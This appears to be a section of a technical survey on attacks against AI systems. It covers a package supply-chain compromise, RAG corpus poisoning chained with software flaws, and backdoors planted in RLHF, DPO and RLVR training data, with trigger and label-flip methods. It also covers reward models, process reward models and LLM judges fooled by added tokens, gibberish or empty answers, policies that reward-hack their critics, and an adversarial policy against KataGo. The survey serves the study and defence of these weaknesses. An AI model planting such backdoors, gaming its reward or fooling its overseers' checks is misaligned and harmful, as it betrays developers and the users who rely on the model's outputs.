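PyPI and LiteLLM removed the two versions on the same day. The company replaced its credentials, paused releases and brought in Google's Mandiant security team. It compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found no tampering. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, which came from a new build system with separate environments for its stages. LiteLLM also began signing its container images so that users can check where the images came from.

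Removing the package did not undo the theft. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), a security advisory, tells anyone who ran the software to assume that the attackers have every credential it could access and to replace them all. For a company whose agent can use email, databases and payment services, that could mean replacing the credentials for most of its systems.

PyPI recommends fixing the exact version and hash of every package. It also suggests waiting about three days before installing a new release, which would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM. But waiting can delay urgent security fixes, so those need an exception. The delay also works only if somebody else installs the release first and notices the problem.

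### How faults in different layers combine

Researchers usually study an attack by assuming that the attacker has a particular kind of access. Corpus poisoning, for example, requires a way to add documents, and many attacks on models require a prompt to reach the model unchanged. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the software and hardware beneath AI systems, that a fault in one layer can supply the access that an attack on another layer assumes. For this reason, they argue, it is often wrong to assume that a compound system is safe because its other parts deny the attacker access.

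They develop the argument in Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*. One of their examples extends PoisonedRAG with a known flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications. The flaw let an ordinary user send a request that altered the database behind the application. An attacker could therefore plant documents in a private collection without any permission to write to it. For a chain of this kind,

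P(chain succeeds) = P(fault gives access) × P(attack works | access)

The second factor can be very high. In the original experiments, PoisonedRAG nearly always succeeded once the planted texts were in the collection. Keeping outsiders from writing to a private collection therefore provides nearly all of its protection against this attack, and an ordinary software bug can remove that protection.

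Banerjee and colleagues describe three levels of attacker: a remote user who can only send requests or add files, a privileged attacker who controls some of the components, and an attacker who can exploit the hardware. An attack that achieves little by itself may still move an attacker from one level to the next. In their main demonstration, they combined software, hardware and model weaknesses to get harmful output past two protective components, but they calculated the overall success rate from separate rates for each stage, some taken from earlier studies.

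The LiteLLM attack followed the same pattern in practice. The attackers used the tampered scanner to get the publishing credentials, then released a malicious version that collected the credentials of the people who installed it. An attacker who obtained a database password this way could plant documents in a company's private collection. The advisories do not report that anyone did this, and attackers with stolen passwords may have easier ways to make money.

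Separate reviews of each layer can easily miss such a chain. A database team might rate a flaw as minor because the collection contains only public product manuals, with nothing worth stealing. The model team might rate corpus poisoning as unlikely because outsiders can't write to the collection. Each judgement is reasonable if the other team's part works, but an attacker who finds the database flaw can rewrite the manuals and change what the assistant tells customers.

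## Corrupted reward models in training

An attacker who can alter the training data can change the model itself, whereas planted documents, injected instructions and malicious tools act on a model after training. Preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers, is an attractive target because it can come from paid annotators, public datasets or chatbot users, and developers rarely know everyone who produced it.

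### From preference pairs to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already hold a conversation. They then train a reward model on pairs of answers that annotators have compared. The formula for reward models in the opening section is the Bradley–Terry formula. Solving it for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

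where p is the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. The gap between two rewards therefore depends only on how often annotators choose one answer over the other.

Next, the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty with strength β keeps the policy close to the original model. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, the result is

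odds of A over B = original odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

No person marks the answers at this stage, so the reward model's faults pass straight into the policy.

### Random errors and planted ones

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant collects pairs of assessments. In each pair, answer A reports that an invoice does not match the company's order, and answer B approves the invoice. If annotators prefer A 90% of the time, the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

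Careless annotators might flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, as it would at any random error rate below 50%.

An attacker can do more damage with far fewer labels. Suppose 1% of the pairs contain a trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the invoice, and the attacker reverses every label on those pairs. If the reward model learns the phrase as an exception, it agrees with honest annotators 90% of the time on ordinary pairs and 10% of the time on pairs with the trigger. Its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.2%. A test on 2,000 pairs has a random error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the developer would probably dismiss the drop, and a test set without the phrase would not show it.

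The table adds the effect on the policy, assuming that the original model wrote the two answers equally often and that β is 0.5.

| Labels | Share preferring A | Reward gap | How often the policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 2.2 | 98.8% |
| 20% flipped at random | 74% | 1.05 | 89.0% |
| All reversed, on pairs with the trigger | 10% | −2.2 | 1.2% |

With these settings, the policy exaggerates the annotators' preferences, including the false one. A supplier who knew the phrase could get nearly every mismatched invoice approved.

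### How much poison the early attacks needed

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test of such an attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker was an annotator who wrote harmful requests ending in a secret trigger word and marked the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this in about 42,500 public preference pairs, using Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

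The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 in all, lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing, but did not lower its accuracy on ordinary prompts. Poisoning 5% of the pairs lowered accuracy under the trigger to 28%, and doubling that share made almost no difference.

The final policy was much harder to corrupt. For models of both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the pairs (roughly 2,100), ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model.

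This is partly because the attacker has less control over the second stage. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the annotators' prompts when they train the policy, so the trigger is still present. But the policy now generates the answers and the reward model grades them, so training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy generates one.

The size of the reward gap also matters. Suppose the original model gives the harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, again with a β of 0.5. A reward gap of 0.3 in favour of the harmful answer raises that share to only 1.8%, even though the reward model already ranks the two answers wrongly. A gap of 2.2 raises it to 45%. In the experiments, the reward model scored harmful answers more favourably as the share of poisoned data increased, which fits this explanation. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels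 because honest annotators often disagree.

They considered 5% probably impractical for a real attacker, but in their own tests 3% was enough when they trained the policy for twice as long or when the attacker targeted a single topic. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an even narrower target, violent requests from users who express anger. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, a model with two billion parameters gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 22% of inputs outside the target group. Violent requests may draw more harmful answers even without poisoning, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

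### How the effect grows

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 22 models and varied the amount of poison. For most of their tests they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces r(A) with

β ln(π(A) / π₀(A))

where π(A) is the probability that the policy writes answer A and π₀(A) is the same probability for the original model. The policy in effect serves as its own reward model, so bad labels reach it in one step.

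One of the attacks was meant to make a model mention a particular company or political topic whenever a trigger appeared. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose in a straight line. For Llama 3 8B and the car maker Tesla, the line was

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share, both written as fractions. According to this formula, Tesla appears in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% with 1% poison, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%.

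Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their formula suggests a milder effect at the low end, since 0.1% poison raises the frequency only from about 0.06% to 0.07%. The greater danger is that the effect then climbs steeply, so a developer who finds that 1% poison does little harm has no reason to expect the same of 5%. The formula is only a rough guide, because for one of the other targets it predicts an impossible frequency of over 100% once poison exceeds about 2.7%.

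With 3% poison, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions of the target by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable, averaged over four targets. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B rose by 6 percentage points when the trigger was an ordinary question, but by 85 to 97 points with three more unusual words or phrases. A low rate with one trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist others.

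Backdoors can also spread to triggers that the attacker never used. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues stated the current year in every prompt and poisoned only the pairs dated 2024 and 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to about 27 for those years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training, while prompts dated 2020 and 2021 got normal answers. A model like this could pass every test its developer ran before a certain date and fail afterwards.

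A model that learns a false preference does not always act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on data containing 10% poisoned pairs learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but they produced that kind of answer less reliably in response to new prompts. DPO has no separate reward model, so the gap that Rando and Tramèr found between ranking answers and writing them is not limited to two-stage training.

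### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker without a trigger can still do a lot of damage by carefully choosing which labels to flip. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into recognisable features, to find the preference pairs that taught a reward model most about safety. They then flipped the labels on 5% of about 102,000 pairs. The table shows how this affected a one-billion-parameter reward model's results on standard tests of how well it ranks answers.

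| Labels flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen for their effect on safety | 71.8 | 91.3 |

A developer who tested only general chat ability would have rated the attacked model slightly above the clean one. Flipping 0.5% of the labels in this way lowered the safety score to 83.1.

Yang, Xu and Lai (May 2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how an attacker could choose which preference labels to flip to produce a particular policy. They studied DPO on a fixed dataset with log-linear policies, a simple kind in which a weighted sum of an answer's features determines its probability. At each step, training adjusts the policy along a gradient, a vector that combines the influence of all the pairs. For these policies, flipping one label changes the gradient by the same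 vector however far training has progressed. That vector is β times the difference between the two answers' features.

The attacker can therefore plan the whole attack in advance. Let g be the gradient that the uncorrupted data produces at the attacker's target policy. If the attacker finds a set of flips whose vectors sum to −g, the total gradient at the target policy becomes zero and training converges to that policy. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods can work well.

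The same mathematics limits what an attacker can do. No flip changes the gradient by more than 2β, so an exact attack needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack with K flips can get close to the target. A developer could use them as a robustness certificate, a proof that an outcome cannot occur while corruption stays within a stated limit.

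In one test on real preference data, Yang and colleagues built the attacker's target so that flipping seven of 50 labels (14%) would reach it. Two algorithms each identified the right seven, and the trained policy ended up about 19 times closer to the target than to the policy that unflipped labels produced. The result shows that an attacker can find a small set of flips quickly when one exists, but it is weaker evidence of how often one exists. In a large language model, the effect of a flip generally changes as training proceeds, so the flips are harder to plan.

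Attackers may also need to flip fewer labels than a straightforward attack would. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts from one set of malicious labels and looks for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips.

### Backdoors when the reward is correct

Developers can often train models on mathematics and programming without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed program assigns the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known solution or running the code the model wrote, so an attacker has no preference labels to flip.

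In *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model without changing the program that checks its answers. They added 200 poisoned prompts, which made up about 2% of the training data. Each prompt combined a checkable question with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request would also leave the question unanswered. A refusal therefore earned no reward, while a response that complied and solved the problem earned the full reward.

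The training algorithm did the rest. It has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a poisoned prompt. Two comply and solve the problem and receive a reward of 1 each, while six refuse and receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the compliant responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the refusals have an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the policy more likely to comply. If all eight were refusals, the rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The attack therefore depends on the model complying occasionally, and Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do so if sampled often enough.

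The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and covered mathematics, science and programming. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded on 61% to 76% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. The models' scores on their main tasks hardly changed. In larger training sets, 200 poisoned prompts worked about as well, so adding clean data did not dilute the attack. However, the trigger is a lengthy set of instructions, which is easier to detect than a single word. The method also works only for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests in general.

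Every reward in this attack correctly reflected whether the mathematics or code was right. The rewards failed to prevent the backdoor because they did not measure whether the model refused harmful requests, which the developer also wanted. This omission does no harm on ordinary training prompts, since a model can solve an equation without giving up any safe behaviour. On the poisoned prompts, however, refusing harmful requests conflicted with earning the reward. A second check for harmful content would remove the incentive to comply, but no simple rule defines harm, so the check would probably have to be a learned critic, the kind of component that the developer had avoided by using verifiable rewards.

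### Defences and their costs

Filtering is meant to remove bad pairs before training. Shi and colleagues used their safety features to discard the 4% of pairs that seemed least consistent with safe behaviour. The safety score of the smaller reward model rose from 92.3 to 94.2, and that of a three-billion-parameter model rose from 94.9 to 96.5. Discarding more pairs gave smaller gains, probably because it also removed rare but useful examples. The datasets had ordinary labelling errors, so the results do not show how well the filter would remove labels that an attacker had chosen to look plausible.

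Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a filter that does not try to identify the attacker's labels. It ranks the pairs by how much a flip could change the gradient and removes the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. For log-linear policies, the flips that survive can shift the average gradient by at most

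Kδ / (N − K)

where N is the number of pairs and δ is the highest score among those that remain. This limit holds for every choice of K flips, including one by an attacker who knows the defence.

The filter also discards honest data. It removes the pairs whose answers differ most, and some of these may be the clearest examples of what the developer wants. This can bias the gradient by up to 4βK/N even if nobody has attacked the data. The developer also has to guess K, and the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels. A gentler version keeps all the pairs but gives the riskiest ones less weight.

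Robust losses change the training formula so that wrong labels have less influence. Random errors are fairly easy to correct. If annotators flip a known share f of labels at random, the true preference rate is

(observed rate − f) / (1 − 2f)

In the invoice example, the formula turns the observed 74% back into 90%, but it does almost nothing against the trigger. The attacker reversed 1% of all labels, so f is 1%, and the formula changes the preference for A on the triggered pairs from 10% to 9.2%, which is further from the truth.

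In one of Fu and colleagues' attacks, the trigger lowered quality scores by an average of 30.0 points under ordinary DPO and 28.6 points under rDPO, which is designed for noisy labels. The drop was 22.7 points under IPO, which is less prone to overfitting. But poisoning also changed the IPO model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent, by about 12 points on average compared with 7 for DPO.

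Other defences look for signs of a backdoor in the data or the trained model. Dutta and colleagues tested six of them on a small Llama model after poisoning 10% of its preference pairs. The attack used 2,000 different angry sentences as triggers instead of a single phrase. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 79.5% of the targeted requests. Five defences left that rate between 70% and 76%. The best, which merges the model's weights with those of other models, reduced it to 54%. It also slightly reduced harmful answers to other inputs, but it requires a suitable model to merge, ideally one without the same backdoor.

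The RLVR backdoor was also hard to remove. Four defences lowered its success rate in one model from 69% to between 57% and 62%. Two of them worked much better on a backdoor planted through ordinary training on example answers, cutting its success rate from 79% to 29% and 24%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they think changes how the model decides what to do, rather than teaching it a fixed response to the trigger.

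Developers can detect a backdoor much more easily if they know the trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test that scores the same two answers with and without a suspected trigger in the prompt. If the ranking reverses, the reward model has a backdoor. The test needs very little computing power, but the developer must first suspect the right trigger. Dutta and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.2 was good at finding poisoned examples only when they told it a good deal about the triggers.

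An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, helps only if the attacker has not corrupted most of them. Suppose a developer splits the preference pairs at random among five reward models, and 1% of the pairs are poisoned. About 1% of each model's data is then poisoned, which was more than enough to corrupt a reward model in Rando and Tramèr's tests, so all five may learn the same false preference. Splitting the data by annotator would work better against a single dishonest annotator, whose labels would reach only one model. Either way, the developer would have to train five models, each on a fifth of the data.

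Buying a second label for each pair may be a better use of the money. Rando and Tramèr's attacker could both write a prompt and choose the winning answer, and they note that developers could give these jobs to different people. Suppose an honest second annotator labels every pair in the invoice example, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which both labels agree. Two honest annotators agree 82% of the time, while an honest annotator agrees with a reversed label 18% of the time, so this filter would reduce the poisoned share of a dataset from 5% to about 1.1%. That is well below the amount needed to affect the final policy in the 2023 experiments, though still enough to corrupt the reward model. The developer would pay for twice as many labels and discard 18% of the honest pairs, including many difficult cases on which reasonable people disagree.

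## Learned critics and search heuristics under attack

A critic can mislead a system even if nobody has poisoned its preference data. Every critic learns from a limited set of examples and gives some bad options high scores. An attacker or the system's own search for high scores can find these errors.

Critics steer systems in several ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n complete drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In step-by-step search, the critic scores unfinished drafts, and the system drops the weakest and continues the rest. In reinforcement learning, training uses the scores to update the model. All three methods favour outputs with high scores, whether or not the scores are right.

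### Best-of-n selection

As the opening section showed, a larger pool of drafts is more likely to contain a bad draft that the critic scores above every good one. If one draft in 1,000 is like this, a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, in which case the critic ranks a bad draft first.

Enlarging the pool also improves its best ordinary draft, but this benefit grows slowly. Suppose that the quality of ordinary drafts, measured in standard deviations from the average, follows a bell curve and that the critic ranks these drafts perfectly. Suppose also that a draft that fools the critic has a quality of −3.

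| Drafts | Quality of the best ordinary draft | Chance that a bad draft wins | Average quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | Almost 100% | −3.0 |

The critic's score for the chosen draft rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that score would keep adding drafts long after the results started getting worse.

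Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they selected harder for the smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

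R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on pools of up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

They also noted that simple random noise in the scores could not explain the fall. Such noise makes the real gain smaller than the scored gain, but does not turn it into a loss. The fall probably came from larger or more systematic errors, such as the badly overrated drafts in the example.

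Similar errors affect robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of arm movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and the system scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the simulator, such as randomly shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 cm.

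Selection still helped on average, but much less than it did with an accurate simulator. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with the accurate simulator. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with the accurate simulator. Results on some tasks got much worse. When the task was handing over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, although Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the effect clearly.

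Khattar and colleagues tried a safety filter that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe, but it did not solve the problem. With errors in the object positions, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter and were selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No rule that uses only the simulator's predictions can remove these movements, because the simulator predicts that they are safe. Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better odds for higher scores, worked somewhat better. It raised safe completion by more than four percentage points for two of the three kinds of simulator error and by about one point for the other.

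### Step-by-step search

In beam search, a common form of step-by-step search, the system might write 64 first steps, keep the eight that the critic scores highest, and write eight continuations of each. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. The critic can save a lot of computing power by stopping bad solutions early, but it can also discard every good one. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good partial solution, the chance that one survives eight rounds is only 66%.

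Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with generating many complete solutions, measuring the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct. On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but trailed by about five when each produced 32. On harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. They also studied a different critic, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined, this critic had discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

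The measure favours the simpler method because it doesn't account for having to pick the right solution from the 32 a system has written. If the system can't test them directly, it needs a critic to choose, which brings back the problem with best-of-n.

At 32 solutions, search fell further behind on harder problems. This is a drawback because developers use search mainly for hard problems. Good partial solutions to such problems are rare, so the critic has to pick them out from many bad ones.

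### Attacks on process reward models

Process reward models can catch an error in the middle of a solution, which a check of the final answer might miss. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three public ones under increasing pressure: two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. If rᵢ is the score for step i of n, the score for the whole solution is

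Skywork: R = rₙ

Qwen: R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Skywork estimates the chance of success at each step, so its last estimate determines the solution's score. Qwen looks for the first wrong step, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

The mildest tests made fixed changes to existing solutions. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution shouldn't affect its score, and it hardly changed the scores of the two larger models. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's average score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered their scores by only 0.07 and 0.20 respectively, although nobody can judge a solution without knowing the problem.

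Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution.

#### Adding tokens to a wrong solution

Tiwari and colleagues next found tokens that raise the scores of wrong solutions by using each model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score. They optimized the tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and tested them on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 contest.

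| Critic | 2024, no tokens | 2024, 50 tokens | 2024, 100 tokens | 2025, no tokens | 2025, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack worked extremely well on the small Skywork model, including on the new problems, but barely affected the larger one. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a larger model bases its judgement on more features, so a few added words are less likely to distort it.

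The attack failed on Qwen, probably because Qwen's overall score is the minimum of its step scores. With Skywork, only the last score counts, so tokens at the end of a solution can override everything before them. Tokens at the end cannot help with Qwen, because each step's score depends only on what comes before it, and adding more scores cannot raise the minimum. Tiwari and colleagues therefore put the tokens between the question and the solution. There, the tokens must raise the worst step's score without lowering any other, but a gain on one step seems to have caused a loss on another.

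This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. On the 2024 solutions, Qwen's score was lower with the optimized tokens than without them, so the search had clearly gone badly, and a better one might still find tokens that work. The three critics also differ in more than their scoring rules, and eight solutions is a very small sample.

#### Training a model on the critic's scores

Reinforcement learning exploited the critics without any deliberate attack. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME problems, using only the critic's score as the reward. By their summary, the trained policies scored above 0.9 with the critic but solved fewer than 4% of the problems.

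With Qwen as the critic, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the critic gives it a perfect score, and because the reward is the lowest score of any step, a one-step answer with a perfect score earns the full reward. The token attack had to raise the scores of solutions that already contained a wrong step, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes the entire answer, so it can avoid wrong steps by leaving out the mathematics.

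A minimum therefore protects against text that hides an error, but not against an answer with no real content. A developer could fix this case by also requiring a correct final answer, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of check.

With the small Skywork model as the critic, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. This policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see what had raised its scores, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording brought it down to 0.472. The share of the gain that came from style was therefore

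(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The other 57% remained after the rewording, but accuracy was too low for much of it to have come from better reasoning. The 43% figure applies only to this critic.

The accuracy is low partly because the policy is a small model that can solve very few AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have earned more of its reward by solving problems correctly. However, a developer without an answer key would have seen only the critic's rising score, with no sign that anything was wrong.

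In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) tried to make a process reward model harder to fool by training it to catch errors that a second model learned to insert into correct steps. Solvers using the resulting reward model were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than solvers using the best competing one. This gain is only indirect evidence of resistance to attack, because the solvers sampled at most five options per step, which puts far less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

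### Reward models and language-model judges

Reward models that score whole answers have similar weaknesses. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair contains a good answer and a similar-looking one with a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step in a legal argument. They tested eight public reward models on 967 of the pairs. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

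Results on some flaws were much worse than the averages. One model preferred the good answer 74% of the time on average, but only 21.4% of the time when the bad answer left out caveats that the good one included. One such weakness is enough for a supplier or a policy in training to exploit. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than models with three billion and eight billion, so size was not reliable protection either.

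HARVE is also the name of the repair that Liu and colleagues propose. These reward models compute a score as r = w · h, where h is a vector that represents the request and the answer, and w is a fixed vector of weights. For pairs that a model gets wrong, they find the directions in which h shifts between the good answer and the bad one. They then reduce the effect of those directions on the score:

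w′ = w − αPw

Here P picks out the part of w that lies along those directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit raised the share of correct preferences by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the flaws it targeted, and it needs no further training. But it requires examples of each flaw, so it cannot target one that only an attacker has found.

Reward models can give high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring gibberish, and they needed only the model's scores, not its internals. In two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the 800 texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, while random gibberish never did.

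In the more successful version, the gibberish averaged 43.8 and the GPT-5 answers 17.5. If these scores followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, people would prefer the gibberish by odds of more than 200 billion to one. A person would spot the gibberish at once, so the danger is mainly where nobody reads the winning answers, as in much of reinforcement learning. The result also shows that a critic's top score on a standard test is weak evidence of how it behaves on inputs that someone has optimized.

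Developers also use ordinary language models as judges. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in these judges when a training run collapsed. The judge was supposed to compare each answer with a reference solution, but the policy learned to write only a short opening phrase, which the judge kept marking as correct. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned nearly the same empty answer from a different critic.

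Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten empty answers, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces a solution. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B marked these as correct 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51%, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, did not reliably help.

After retraining, the judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers. The researchers had taken 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to the training data. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The ten empty answers were not in the training data but resemble examples that were, so the retrained judges may still accept bad answers of a quite different kind. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey,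 reports that changing only the judge's prompt template can shift its robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

### Tree search and the KataGo attack

Programs that play board games combine a critic with a much more thorough search. KataGo, the strongest public program for the game of Go, has a neural network with two main outputs. One gives each possible move a probability of being the best, and the other, the value network, estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. From a position x, it follows the move c with the highest value of

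V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

and repeats this until it reaches a position outside the tree, which the network then evaluates. V̄(c) is the average of the value network's estimates for all the positions examined after move c, and π(c) is the move's probability. S is the number of positions in the tree from a given point onwards, and α balances the two terms. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest result. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move with the most positions below it.

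Suppose α is 1 and the tree has 401 positions. Move A is a blunder, but the value network gives it a 99% chance of winning. It has a probability of 80%, and the search has already examined 319 positions after it. Move B would save the game, but its average estimate is 90%, its probability is 2% and it has only three positions. The formula gives

A: 0.99 + 0.80 × 20 / 320 = 1.04

B: 0.90 + 0.02 × 20 / 4 = 1.00

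The next position therefore goes to move A. The value network acts as a search heuristic here, so its error directs most of the search to the wrong move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The researchers did not alter KataGo, and their adversary could only make legal moves. During training, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, which anyone can do because the program is public.

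Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but it rarely worked unless KataGo played with little or no search. A fixed rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained another adversary against the protected program, and this one exploited a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

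This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% at ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Each of these last two win rates comes from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be chance.

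The same adversary loses to amateurs. It exploits a particular weakness in KataGo, and finding that weakness took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

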